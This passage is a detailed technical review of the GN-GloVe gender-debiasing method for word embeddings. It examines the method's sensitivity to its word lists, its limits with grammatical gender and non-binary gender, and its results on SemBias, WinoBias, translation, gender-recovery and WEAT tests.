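An occupation with almost no lean can change sign after only a small shift, so the size of the changes matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that, about two thirds of the time, switching from one pair to another moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation, calculated from the scores of some 48,000 common words. Capitalization also mattered. When they compared the leanings measured with "she" and "he" to those measured with "She" and "He", and did the same for the other nine pairs, the average agreement was between 0.39 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For "gal" and "guy" it was as low as 0.03 by one measure.

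GN-GloVe is less exposed to this than a method that uses one pair, because v_g is an average over many. It is also unaffected by how the words are paired. Splitting the sum in the definition of v_g gives

v_g = (1/n) Σ w_male(a) − (1/n) Σ w_female(a)

which is the average of the male words minus the average of the female words. Matching "he" with "mother" and "father" with "she" would leave v_g exactly the same. J_D doesn't depend on the pairing either.

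This is an advantage over principal component analysis, the technique used in Hard Debias. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten standard pairs, so that each female word had an arbitrary male partner, no single direction dominated any more, and the words at the two ends of the strongest one no longer divided clearly into male and female. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the experiments from scratch because the original code was not public, and got the same result. In their version, "she" and "his" were at the same end of the strongest direction from the shuffled pairs.

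The choice of words for the lists still matters a great deal. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers and tested how well pairs of lists separate. For each pair, they subtracted the average vector of one list from that of the other, as in the formula for v_g, and ranked the whole vocabulary along that direction. Their "coherence" score is the distance between the two lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, two lists of eight family words and pronouns scored 0.909, while GN-GloVe's lists scored 0.375.

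That score is low for lists meant to define gender, probably in part because of the odd entries described above. The result doesn't apply directly to GN-GloVe, because Antoniak and Mimno trained their vectors with word2vec on a much smaller corpus, where rare words have noisy vectors, and because GN-GloVe has J_D to force the two lists apart. But J_D acts only on w(g), and v_g is computed from w(a), where no term separates the lists. If Zhao and colleagues computed v_g from pairs like "hosts" and "hostesses", it could represent gender similarly poorly. If they used a few clean pairs such as "he" and "she", we can infer little about J_E from the low score.

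The length of the lists is probably not the problem. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) tests a method that shrinks several directions of the vector space by different amounts. Longer lists of gendered words gave better debiasing of static vectors, but the results were less clear for vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) extends the work to language models and again reports that results vary significantly with the word lists, the text used to compute the words' vectors and whether outliers are removed.

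Antoniak and Mimno also show how the choice of list could change a study's conclusion. They imagine a scholar who asks whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They measured how close six lists of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. Two of the lists come from Zhao and colleagues, one of female-definition words and one of words stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "receptionist". The lists gave roughly the same results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography, so the scholar could find a difference between the genres with one list and none with another. Van der Togt and colleagues found similarly large variation between lists.

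All of these studies measured or altered vectors from other models. They give good reason to expect that GN-GloVe would change with its word lists, but they don't show by how much. Measuring that would require retraining it several times on the same corpus with different lists.

### Sorting words by dictionary vote

A larger list would leave fewer gendered words to be treated as neutral, and dictionaries offer a way to build one without a classifier trained on biased vectors. Kumar and colleagues designed such a procedure, the Knowledge Based Classifier. It goes through the vocabulary and assigns each word to a set to preserve or a set to debias:

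1. Stop words (very common words like "the") and anything that contains non-alphabetic characters go into the preserved set, because debiasing them has no practical use.
2. First names and a small set of gendered reference words, such as "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", go there too.
3. For every other word, the program looks up the definition in each dictionary. If more than half of the dictionaries use one of the reference words in the definition, the word is gender-specific and joins the preserved set.
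4. Everything left over goes into the set to debias.

Kumar and colleagues used two dictionaries, WordNet and the Oxford dictionary. The vote requires more than half, so both dictionaries must agree, which is how the procedure can overrule WordNet on "vest". On the same Wikipedia vocabulary that GN-GloVe used, the procedure preserved 47,912 words and left 274,724 to debias.

They compared it with the kind of classifier Bolukbasi and colleagues used, a support vector machine (SVM), on 352 gender-specific words and 352 others, most of them occupations:

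| | Dictionary vote | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| Share of flagged words that are gender-specific (precision) | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| Share of gender-specific words flagged (recall) | 81.3% | 59.4% |

By these percentages, the dictionary vote missed 66 of the 352 gendered words and the SVM missed 143, but the dictionary vote wrongly flagged 33 neutral words and the SVM only 6. Which is better depends on which mistake does more harm. In GN-GloVe, a wrongly flagged occupation would go onto a gendered list and be pushed to a pole, which is some reason to prefer the SVM. False alarms also matter more in a real vocabulary than in this test, because a real vocabulary has far more neutral words than gendered ones, while the test has equal numbers of each.

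Words missing from the dictionaries can't explain the lower precision, though Kumar and colleagues suggest they may. Under their algorithm, a word missing from either dictionary cannot get two votes, so the procedure treats it as neutral. If the word is gendered, this lowers recall. The false positives must come from elsewhere, most likely from neutral words whose definitions happen to mention a man or a woman.

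The test is also limited because Kumar and colleagues took its 352 gender-specific words from GN-GloVe's lists. The figures therefore measure agreement with those lists, so a program that called "governors" neutral would lose a point.

The procedure would not provide all the information GN-GloVe requires, because it separates gendered words from neutral ones without identifying each word's gender. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) describes a method that determines a word's gender by combining Merriam-Webster, WordNet and Dictionary.com. It was right for 84% of the words tested in a random sample of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. An and colleagues' DD-GloVe searches for its seed words automatically.

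### Languages with grammatical gender

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method "can be applied in any language" for which there is a list of gender-definition words, and they suggest gendered pronouns as an example. Some languages lack these, including Hungarian, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". Sun and colleagues cite a program that translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian and back, and returned the sentences with the pronouns swapped. A Hungarian list would have to start from words like "mother" and "father" instead.

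Languages with grammatical gender present a harder problem. In Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives agree with it, so "mesa" (table) and "mujer" (woman) both occur with "la" and with feminine adjectives. GloVe learns from these shared contexts. Once J_D has pushed "mujer" and the other female seed words to one end of w(g), the best way to fit their counts is to give "la" a context vector that leans the same way. J_G then pulls "mesa" and every other feminine noun towards the female end too.

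The reserved coordinate and v_g would then both mix social and grammatical gender. "Mesa" is a neutral word by definition, so J_E would penalize its component along v_g, although that component mostly reflects grammar rather than stereotypes. Agreement also produces very uneven counts. "La" could easily be more than 7.4 times as common next to "mujer" as next to "hombre" (man). That is a larger ratio than w(g) can account for within its limits, so some of the difference would have to stay in w(a).

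Occupations are also difficult in Spanish, which has "enfermero" for a male nurse and "enfermera" for a female one. Both are gender-definition words, so J_E has no single neutral word to act on. The lists would need every such pair, many more than 222 entries, and J_D would separate the two forms without changing which is closer to "hospital" or "surgeon".

A year after the original paper, Sun and colleagues, including two of GN-GloVe's designers, Jieyu Zhao and Kai-Wei Chang, were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether GN-GloVe or Hard Debias could extend beyond English, especially to languages with grammatical gender. Kumar and colleagues restrict their own method to languages without grammatical gender. They also cite 2019 work by Zhou and colleagues on Spanish and French, which defines one direction for grammatical gender and another for the gender in a word's meaning. GN-GloVe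 would probably need a similar split, with seed words for each kind of gender and a penalty only on the direction for gender in meaning.

### The restriction to two genders

GN-GloVe also assumes that there are two genders. J_D has one word list for each, v_g points from one to the other, and w(g) is a single number with "male" at one end and "female" at the other. A value near zero, in the middle of that scale, could mean that a word has nothing to do with gender, like "gravel", or that it refers to people who are neither men nor women. A word like "nonbinary" is on neither gendered list, so the objective treats it the same way as "gravel".

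Antoniak and Mimno list this assumption among the "reductive definitions" that can distort a study's findings, though they accept that researchers sometimes adopt it to measure biases that would otherwise go unexamined. Sun and colleagues note that work on debiasing has largely ignored non-binary genders. They name one exception, by Manzini and colleagues, which replaces word pairs with larger groups that have one word for each category.

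Zhao and colleagues leave extending the method beyond two genders to future work. Their notation already allows the reserved part to have more than one coordinate, and the L2 form of J_D could give a third list its own target, away from the line between the other two. J_E would then have to penalise two directions instead of one. Finding the words may be harder than changing the formulas. English has hundreds of words like "countrywoman" and "abbot", but few whose definitions specify a non-binary person, and singular "they", the most frequent candidate, is spelled the same as the plural.

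## What tests of the vectors found: analogies, word similarity and coreference

Zhao and colleagues tested GN-GloVe against ordinary GloVe and Hard-GloVe. Later studies repeated several of the tests, usually with the vectors Zhao's team had released.

### How far occupations lean towards "he" or "she"

The most direct test projects the vectors of occupation words onto the line from "he" to "she" and averages the sizes of the projections. Zhao and colleagues got an average of 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 for Hard-GloVe, which uses the older method (76% lower).

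This order is expected, since J_E is only a penalty and Hard Debias removes the whole gender component. Hard-GloVe probably has some lean left because the direction of "he" minus "she" differs slightly from g. Any occupation that the classifier wrongly flagged as gendered also keeps its full lean.

GN-GloVe's average of 0.052 is barely above the 0.046 expected for a random direction. But the average includes only the size of each word's lean, so it doesn't show whether the remaining leans still follow the stereotypes, with "nurse" on one side and "doctor" on the other. Zhao and colleagues also don't specify whether they projected the whole GN-GloVe vector or only w(a). If they projected the whole vector, the 0.052 includes stereotypes that the method is designed to store in w(g).

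They also plotted the cosine between each occupation's w(a) and v_g, which was closer to zero than in GloVe. This is weaker evidence because J_E penalises almost the same quantity during training. Kaneko and Bollegala made a similar plot for more kinds of words, using "he" minus "she" in place of v_g. Both methods reduced the gender lean of stereotyped and neutral words, but Hard-GloVe also shifted gendered words towards the male end.

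### SemBias: telling definitions from stereotypes

Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called SemBias to test whether vectors distinguish gender definitions from gender stereotypes. Each item has four pairs of words. The words in one pair differ in gender by definition, such as "widower" and "widow", and those in another differ by stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The other two pairs, such as "dog" and "cat" or "book" and "magazine", are similar in meaning but unrelated to gender. The program picks the pair whose difference vector has the highest cosine similarity with "he" minus "she", and the definition pair counts as correct. Because the program chooses among four fixed pairs, SemBias avoids the flaw that Nissim and colleagues found in the usual analogy code.

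The test has 440 items, one for each combination of 22 definition pairs and 20 stereotype pairs. Each item also includes two unrelated pairs from a list of 29. Random guessing would pick the definition pair 25% of the time, the stereotype pair 25% and an unrelated pair 50%.

Two of the 22 definition pairs were not among GN-GloVe's seed words. Zhao and colleagues report the 40 items that use them separately:

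| | Definition | Stereotype | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all 440 items | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Hard-GloVe, all 440 items | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| GN-GloVe, all 440 items | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| GloVe, 40 items | 57.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Hard-GloVe, 40 items | 25% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| GN-GloVe, 40 items | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Converting the percentages to counts makes the 97.7% less impressive. GN-GloVe made ten mistakes on the 440 items, all of them on the 40 items with unseen pairs. It got all 400 items with seed pairs right, compared with 330 for GloVe and 360 for Hard-GloVe.

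A perfect score on the seed pairs mostly shows that J_D did its job. Suppose that the words of every seed pair, including "he" and "she", differ by 2 in the reserved coordinate. Let their differences in the other 299 coordinates have length 3 and point in unrelated directions. The cosine between two such difference vectors is then

(2 × 2) / (√13 × √13) ≈ 0.31

If "doctor" and "nurse" differ by only 0.6 in the reserved coordinate, and by the same length of 3 elsewhere, the cosine of their difference with "he" minus "she" is about 0.11. The definition pair's cosine is much higher, even though the other coordinates contain no common gender direction.

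The 40 unseen items are a fairer but much smaller test. GN-GloVe got 30 right, GloVe 23 and Hard-GloVe 10. GN-GloVe and GloVe both score much lower here than on the full set. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that GN-GloVe does not generalise well to these items, but the drop in GloVe's score suggests that the two pairs are harder. GN-GloVe leads GloVe by 17.5 percentage points on both the subset and the full set.

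That lead is a difference of seven items. The exact 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 59 to 87% for 30 out of 40 and from about 41 to 73% for 23 out of 40. Both intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the items were independent, when all 40 reuse the same two definition pairs. The result supports the idea that w(g) captures gender for words outside the lists, but two pairs are too few to tell how reliably it does so.

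Hard-GloVe scored 25%, the same as guessing, probably because the classifier missed some of these words and Hard Debias therefore removed gender from their vectors.

Kaneko and Bollegala list Hard-GloVe's last two figures in the opposite order, giving 9.5% stereotype and 6.4% unrelated for all items, and 47.5% stereotype and 27.5% unrelated for the subset. Kumar and colleagues keep the original order for the full set. In the corrections published with their code, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues fix the spelling of "Hard-GloVe" in this table but don't mention the column order. The original order seems more plausible, because its subset figures of 25, 27.5 and 47.5% are close to what guessing would give. The share of correct answers is the same in both versions.

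### Whether the vectors still represent words well

A method could remove gender by ruining the vectors, so Zhao and colleagues also ran standard tests of the vectors' quality. In a similarity test, people rate how similar pairs of words are, and the score is the Spearman correlation between their ratings and the cosines between the words' vectors, multiplied by 100. In an analogy test, the program completes "A is to B as C is to …", and the score is the percentage it gets right.

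| Test | GloVe | Hard-GloVe | GN-GloVe, L1 | GN-GloVe, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: WS353 | 62.0 | 61.2 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| Similarity: RG-65 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Similarity: MTurk-287 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Similarity: MTurk-771 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Similarity: RW (rare words) | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| Similarity: MEN | 72.2 | 72.2 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Analogies: Google | 70.8 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
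| Analogies: MSR | 45.8 | 45.8 | 43.7 | 43.6 |

GN-GloVe's similarity scores are slightly higher than GloVe's on every dataset except RG-65, where the L1 version scores 1.2 points lower and the L2 version 1.1 points higher. RG-65 has only 65 pairs, so a change of that size means little.

Similarity ratings can reflect stereotypes. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that raters of the MEN pairs judged "sexy" more similar to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy", so biased vectors can score well. They made balanced versions of six datasets by adding the opposite-gender counterpart of each gendered pair with the same rating. For example, "baby" and "father" got the rating of "baby" and "mother". GN-GloVe still beat GloVe on five of the six, with RG-65 again the exception, so its advantage doesn't come from stereotyped ratings. However, copying a rating is only a substitute for asking people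 again, and few pairs were added (122 to MEN's 3,000).

Nobody has shown why restricting gender would improve similarity scores. The largest gains are on rare words and on the MEN benchmark, neither of which has much to do with gender. One possible explanation is that GN-GloVe limits every coordinate to between −1 and 1, which could keep noisy vectors from growing large. Ordinary GloVe has no such limit, so training it with the same limit and no other change would test this.

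The drop in analogy scores is small but consistent. On the Google set of about 19,500 questions, a drop of 1.9 points means roughly 370 more wrong answers. Kaneko and Bollegala tested the released vectors and found that the score fell from 70.3 to 68.6, with losses on both the meaning questions and the grammar questions. An and colleagues trained GN-GloVe themselves on another copy of Wikipedia and got almost the same result, a fall from 70.5 to 68.8. They also tested how well the vectors sort words into categories. GN-GloVe gained 0.3 points on one dataset and lost between 2.5 and 6.4 on the other three.

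Hard-GloVe loses nothing on analogies, as one would expect from a method that removes one direction from existing vectors. GN-GloVe trains every vector anew under extra constraints, so all of them can change. Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe GN-GloVe as isolating gender "without sacrificing the functionality of the embedding model", though a loss of two points would hardly matter for most uses.

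### Coreference resolution and WinoBias

Coreference resolution means working out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. A program that does this can use word vectors as input, so stereotypes in the vectors can cause wrong answers.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the WinoBias dataset to measure such bias. One sentence in it is "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." The pronoun refers to the CEO, and the sentence is pro-stereotypical because most CEOs are men (39% are women, according to the US labour statistics the dataset uses). The anti-stereotypical version replaces "he" with "she", which still refers to the CEO, so an unbiased system should do equally well on both versions.

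WinoBias has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, split equally between development and testing. Type 1 sentences, like the one above, require knowledge of the world, such as who is in a position to raise a salary. Type 2 sentences contain grammatical clues and are easier. The usual measure of bias is the gap in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Some later work uses the gap in precision or recall instead, as *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) describes, but all the gaps below use F1.

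Zhao and colleagues trained a 2017 neural coreference system on OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text, once with each set of vectors. With GloVe, the system scored 76.2 on pro-stereotypical sentences and 46.0 on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 30.2 points. With GN-GloVe, it scored 72.4 and 51.9, a gap of 20.5 points. Dropping w(g) from the GN-GloVe vectors reduced the gap to 16.1 points, and with Hard-GloVe the gap was 15.7.

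The lower score on pro-stereotypical sentences is a sign that the method is working, because a system that relies on a stereotype to link "he" to the CEO should get some of those sentences wrong when the stereotype weakens. The average over both kinds of sentence rose slightly, from 61.1 to 62.2. On ordinary OntoNotes text the score barely changed, from 66.5 to 66.2, or to 65.9 without w(g).

Three later studies give new measurements. Wang and colleagues used the released GN-GloVe vectors and the same coreference system. An and colleagues used vectors they had trained themselves and another implementation of the system. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, put the released vectors into a newer system from 2018, which also uses ELMo, a model that computes each word's vector from its sentence. The gaps on Type 1 sentences were:

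| | GloVe | GN-GloVe | GN-GloVe(w_a) | Hard-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 30.2 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 29.0 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 19.7 |
| An and colleagues | 11.07 | 3.89 | – | – |
| Dawkins | 29.0 | – | 2.3 | 7.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report gaps of 30.2 for GloVe, 20.5 for GN-GloVe and 15.7 for Hard-GloVe, but they took these figures from Zhao and colleagues. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) reuses the same results, so neither paper is a replication. Kumar and colleagues add gaps of 18.8 for Kaneko and Bollegala's method and 0.4 for their own, RAN-Debias.

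GN-GloVe had a clearly smaller gap than GloVe in every study that measured it, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. With the full vectors, GN-GloVe removed 32% of the gap in the original study, 59% in Wang and colleagues' and 65% in An and colleagues'. The range is wider with w(a) alone, from 47% in the original study to 92% in Dawkins's.

### Why the sizes differ

The first two rows of the table make the most informative comparison because the experiments differ so little. Wang and colleagues used the same released vectors, coreference system and training data as Zhao and colleagues, but got 12.0 instead of 20.5. If the released vectors are the ones from the paper, the corpus and word lists can't explain the difference, so it must come from training the coreference system, which starts from random values and depends on many settings.

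None of these studies reports how much scores vary over repeated runs. The scores also have sampling error. Dawkins counts 396 sentences on each side of the test, which gives an accuracy near 60% a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the standard error for F1 should be similar. A difference of four or five points between two methods in one study is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

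These results don't settle whether GN-GloVe or Hard Debias reduces the gap more. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap for Hard-GloVe than for full GN-GloVe, and Wang and colleagues found the reverse. GN-GloVe(w_a) did about as well as Hard-GloVe in the original study and better in the two later ones. On the Type 2 sentences, however, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 2.3 for Hard-GloVe, 6.9 for GN-GloVe and 6.7 for GN-GloVe(w_a), compared with 15.2 for GloVe.

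Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger version of Hard Debias that removes the gender component from every word, including "he" and "she". Its Type 1 gap was 10.4, about half that of ordinary Hard-GloVe and almost the same as that of GN-GloVe(w_a). So part of the gap seems to depend on how much gender the vectors for pronouns contain, not just those for occupations.

An and colleagues' system had a gap of only 11.07 with ordinary GloVe, compared with about 30 in the other studies. Its gap of 3.89 with GN-GloVe is low in large part because the gap was already small, so the 65% reduction is the fairer number to compare. The system was also weaker overall, scoring about 60.5 on OntoNotes compared with about 66 in the first two studies.

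The coreference system can also learn stereotypes from its own training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that over 80% of the people whom OntoNotes refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and that phrases for men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. They separated the two sources of bias on their development sentences, after replacing all names with neutral labels. The gap was 21.3 with ordinary vectors and 7.9 with vectors treated by Hard Debias. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training data reduced the gap to 5.9 with ordinary vectors and 1.1 with treated ones. Even perfectly neutral vectors might therefore leave a gap, and its size will depend on how much bias a particular system learns from OntoNotes.

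RAN-Debias's results show the risk of relying on any one system. Its gap was 0.4 in Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the 2017 system and 19.6 in Dawkins's experiment with the 2018 system. GN-GloVe's results vary less, and always in the same direction.

Dawkins also tested the vectors on her own dataset, SoWinoBias, which has no gendered pronouns. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", the word "they" refers to the nurse, which fits the stereotype that people comment on women's looks. Swapping the two occupations gives the anti-stereotypical version. With GloVe, the system's accuracy was 17.4 points higher on the pro-stereotypical sentences. With GN-GloVe(w_a), the gap was 18.3 points, so the vectors that almost closed the WinoBias gap did not narrow this one. GN-GloVe's training objective has no term that weakens the link between "nurse" and "beautiful".

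Adding gender-swapped training data reduced the SoWinoBias gap to 2.4 with GN-GloVe(w_a) and to 6.4 with plain GloVe, but raised it to 27.0 with Hard-GloVe. On WinoBias, swapped data with GN-GloVe(w_a) overcorrected, and the system did 7.0 points better on the anti-stereotypical sentences than on the stereotypical ones. These swings are hard to explain and again suggest that single training runs are noisy.

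### Whether the word lists explain the result

An and colleagues suggest that GN-GloVe did well in their experiment because the WinoBias occupations are probably among the words that Zhao and colleagues compiled as male and female, so the method "could easily force these words to be completely neutral". If they are right, we would learn little from the WinoBias results about words that nobody had listed.

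The explanation reverses the effect of the objective, which would make listed occupations more gendered rather than neutral, as in the earlier example of "nurse" on the female list. An and colleagues kept all the dimensions in this experiment, including w(g), so the coreference system could have used the exaggerated difference. If it did, one would expect a larger gap rather than a smaller one.

The 40 occupations, which include "carpenter", "nurse" and "secretary", are also unlikely to be on those lists. Zhao and colleagues assigned words by their dictionary definitions, and An and colleagues found no gendered word in the Oxford dictionary's definitions of 39 of the occupations. Kumar and colleagues also counted the occupations as neutral in their test of word classifiers. An and colleagues may have been thinking of the separate lists of stereotyped words used in this line of research.

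A simpler explanation is that the occupations are in the neutral class and J_E reduced their gender components as intended. Under this explanation, the 40 occupations have no advantage over any other neutral word.

### Translation into Spanish

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, tried GN-GloVe in an English–Spanish translation system. They trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the same 16.6 million sentence pairs as the translation system, and adapted the English word lists to Spanish by hand. They used the vectors as starting values on the English side of the system, the Spanish side, or both. Training the system then adjusted the vectors further, with nothing to preserve the split between w(a) and w(g).

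General translation quality changed little. On the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation, the system scored 29.78 without pre-trained vectors. Using pre-trained vectors for both languages raised the score to 30.62 with GloVe and 30.74 with GN-GloVe. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà say that the treated vectors do not reduce quality, but using GN-GloVe for English alone gave 29.12, lower than using no pre-trained vectors.

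Their test of gender uses about a thousand sentences in which the speaker has known "her", "him", Mary or John for a long time and then mentions what "my friend" does for a living. Spanish requires either "amiga" for a female friend or "amigo" for a male one. All the systems were almost always right for "him" and John. For Mary, the percentage of sentences with "amiga" varied enormously:

| Starting vectors | English side | Spanish side | Both sides |
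|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.0 | 4.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard-GloVe | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 7.7 | 51.8 | 56.4 |

Without pre-trained vectors the figure was 69.5%, so GN-GloVe made the system worse at this in all three positions. That would make sense if J_E treated "Mary" as neutral, because the translator needs the name's gender here. Unlike in WinoBias, a system does better on this test by using gender, so a method that removes gender can do badly on it even when it works as intended.

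The figures are too erratic to support a firm conclusion, though. Hard-GloVe dropped from 99.5% with the vectors on the English side to zero with them on the Spanish side. Even for "her", where the pronoun leaves no doubt about gender, GloVe on the English side produced "amiga" only 2.6% of the time and Hard-GloVe on the Spanish side 12.0%. Of the three, only GN-GloVe stayed at 97% or above for "her". These swings look more like chance variation in training than effects of gender in the vectors.

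Escudé Font and Costa-jussà also report that GN-GloVe on both sides was better at giving the occupation itself a feminine form. In their example about a refrigeration mechanic, only this version produced "mecánica", while the others produced the masculine "mecánico". They name a few other technical jobs with the same improvement but give no overall rate.

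## How much gender can still be recovered from the neutralised coordinates

Zhao and colleagues measured bias with tests that all involve openly gendered words such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg instead compared neutral words with each other. Words that lean towards the same gender in ordinary GloVe tend to lie close together, and they still do in GN-GloVe. A program can therefore usually work out from a word's GN-GloVe vector which gender the word leaned towards in ordinary GloVe.

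### Sorting words by their former lean

Gonen and Goldberg used the released GN-GloVe vectors and the GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They took the 50,000 most frequent words and removed those on GN-GloVe's gendered lists, those longer than 20 characters and those containing a capital letter, digit or punctuation mark, which left 47,698. They labelled each remaining word male or female by its projection on "he" minus "she" in ordinary GloVe, then tried to recover the labels from GN-GloVe.

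One test takes the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean. The k-means algorithm divides them into two clusters of nearby vectors without using the gender labels. The clusters matched the labels for all 1,000 words with GloVe and for 85.6% of them with GN-GloVe. A random division would match about half.

In another test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender lean, half of them male and half female. They trained an SVM, a classifier, on a random 1,000 to predict which way each word leans, using a version that can draw curved boundaries between the two classes. On the other 4,000 words, it was right 96.53% of the time with GN-GloVe and 98.65% with GloVe, which is 139 mistakes compared with 54.

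The classifier result is stronger evidence than the k-means result, because k-means splits words along whatever differences are largest, and those may have little to do with gender. It can therefore score badly on vectors from which a classifier could easily recover gender.

Gonen and Goldberg also calculated the share of each word's nearest neighbours that had a male label. In GN-GloVe, this share had a correlation of 0.736 with the word's original lean across the vocabulary, compared with 0.773 in GloVe. For professions alone, the correlation was 0.792, compared with 0.820. Squaring these two figures shows that the original lean accounts for about 63% of the variation in professions' share of male neighbours in GN-GloVe and 67% in GloVe.

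Kumar and colleagues published rankings of the words closest to "nurse". "Woman" fell from 25th in GloVe to 237th in GN-GloVe, and "mother" fell from 27th to 127th. But "housekeeper" only moved from 29th to 28th. "Nurses" and "midwife" stayed first and second, as they should.

Some of the recovered information is not stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg print examples only for the Google News vectors on which they tested Hard Debias, where the words with the strongest female lean include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". "Mums" is a gendered word missing from the exclusion lists, and the link between "breastfeeding" and women is not a stereotype. Further down the lists are "sew" and "watercolors" on the female side and "teammates" and "knee_surgery" on the male side. A classifier could do well on such words by distinguishing crafts from sport, and removing that difference from the vectors would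 lose part of what the words mean. The test words also have the strongest leans in the vocabulary, so accuracy would probably be lower for a typical word.

If Gonen and Goldberg left out w(g), their results refute Zhao and colleagues' statement that the information in w(a) is "independent of gender influence". Gonen and Goldberg don't say whether they left it out, but later studies that did got similar results.

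### Why a zero projection is not independence

An invented example shows how gender information can remain after the gender direction is removed. Let "he" be (1, 0) and "she" be (−1, 0), so the first coordinate is the gender direction. The second coordinate separates work with tools from work in hospitals and offices.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.5 | −0.7 |
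| receptionist | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| carpenter | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| mechanic | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Setting the first coordinate of all four occupations to zero makes each exactly as close to "he" as to "she", and J_E becomes zero. But the rule "negative means female", applied to the second coordinate, still sorts all four correctly, with "nurse" and "receptionist" on one side and "carpenter" and "mechanic" on the other.

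The same argument works in 299 dimensions. Let m_M be the average w(a) of the neutral words that lean male, and m_F the average of those that lean female. If J_E is zero, then

v_g·(m_M − m_F) = 0

This means only that the difference between the two averages, which is (0, 1.2) in the example, is at right angles to v_g. The difference can still be large, and a classifier can use it. Independence is a much stronger condition because it requires that nothing in w(a) helps predict a word's lean.

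For Hard Debias, it is easy to check Gonen and Goldberg's point that most pairs of words keep their earlier similarity. Before the vectors are rescaled, removing the gender direction g changes the dot product of two neutral words from w·v to

w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

If both gender components have the average size that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations, 0.08, the dot product changes by only their product, 0.0064. This calculation does not apply to GN-GloVe, which trains its vectors from scratch. But its J_G term fits the same co-occurrence counts as the original GloVe, which keeps words with similar contexts close together.

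### The Word Embedding Association Test

Gonen and Goldberg's remaining experiments use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It copies a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It compares two sets of target words, such as words about careers and words about family, with two sets of attribute words, such as men's and women's names. Each target word w gets a score

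s(w) = (average cosine with the men's names) − (average cosine with the women's names)

If "salary" has an average cosine of 0.20 with the men's names and 0.14 with the women's, its score is 0.06. The effect size is

d = (average s of the career words − average s of the family words) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

The effect size can be at most about 2. To get a p-value, the program repeatedly divides the same target words into two groups at random and counts how often the association is at least as strong as it is for the original groups.

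Gonen and Goldberg used names in all three experiments because the debiasing methods already handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. Each set of target words had eight words, for example "executive" and "salary" for careers and "cousins" and "wedding" for family. The p-values for GN-GloVe were 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ for careers and family, 0.00031 for mathematics and the arts, and 0.0064 for science and the arts. Sixteen words can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, so these p-values correspond to 1, 4 and about 82 of the possible divisions. The associations are therefore very unlikely to come from a chance grouping of the words. They are also harder to dismiss because J_E probably acted on both the names and the target words.

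These p-values show that an association exists in GN-GloVe, but not whether it is weaker than in GloVe. Wang and colleagues give the effect sizes needed for that comparison:

| Effect size | GloVe | GN-GloVe | GN-GloVe(w_a) | Hard-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.55 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Science and arts | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.16 |

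By this measure, GN-GloVe did not reduce the association of gender with careers and family, and it more than doubled the association of gender with mathematics and the arts. The latter association was not statistically significant in GloVe (p = 0.14) but was in GN-GloVe (p = 0.006).

The increase is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The effect size, d, is relative to the spread of the scores, so halving every word's association with the names would leave it unchanged. A higher d means that the names separate the two groups of words more cleanly, not necessarily that the associations are stronger. Each group also has only eight words. If we treat them as a sample of possible words, an effect size of 0.55 has a standard error of roughly 0.5. The safest reading is that GN-GloVe did not reduce these associations, while Hard Debias greatly reduced two of the three.

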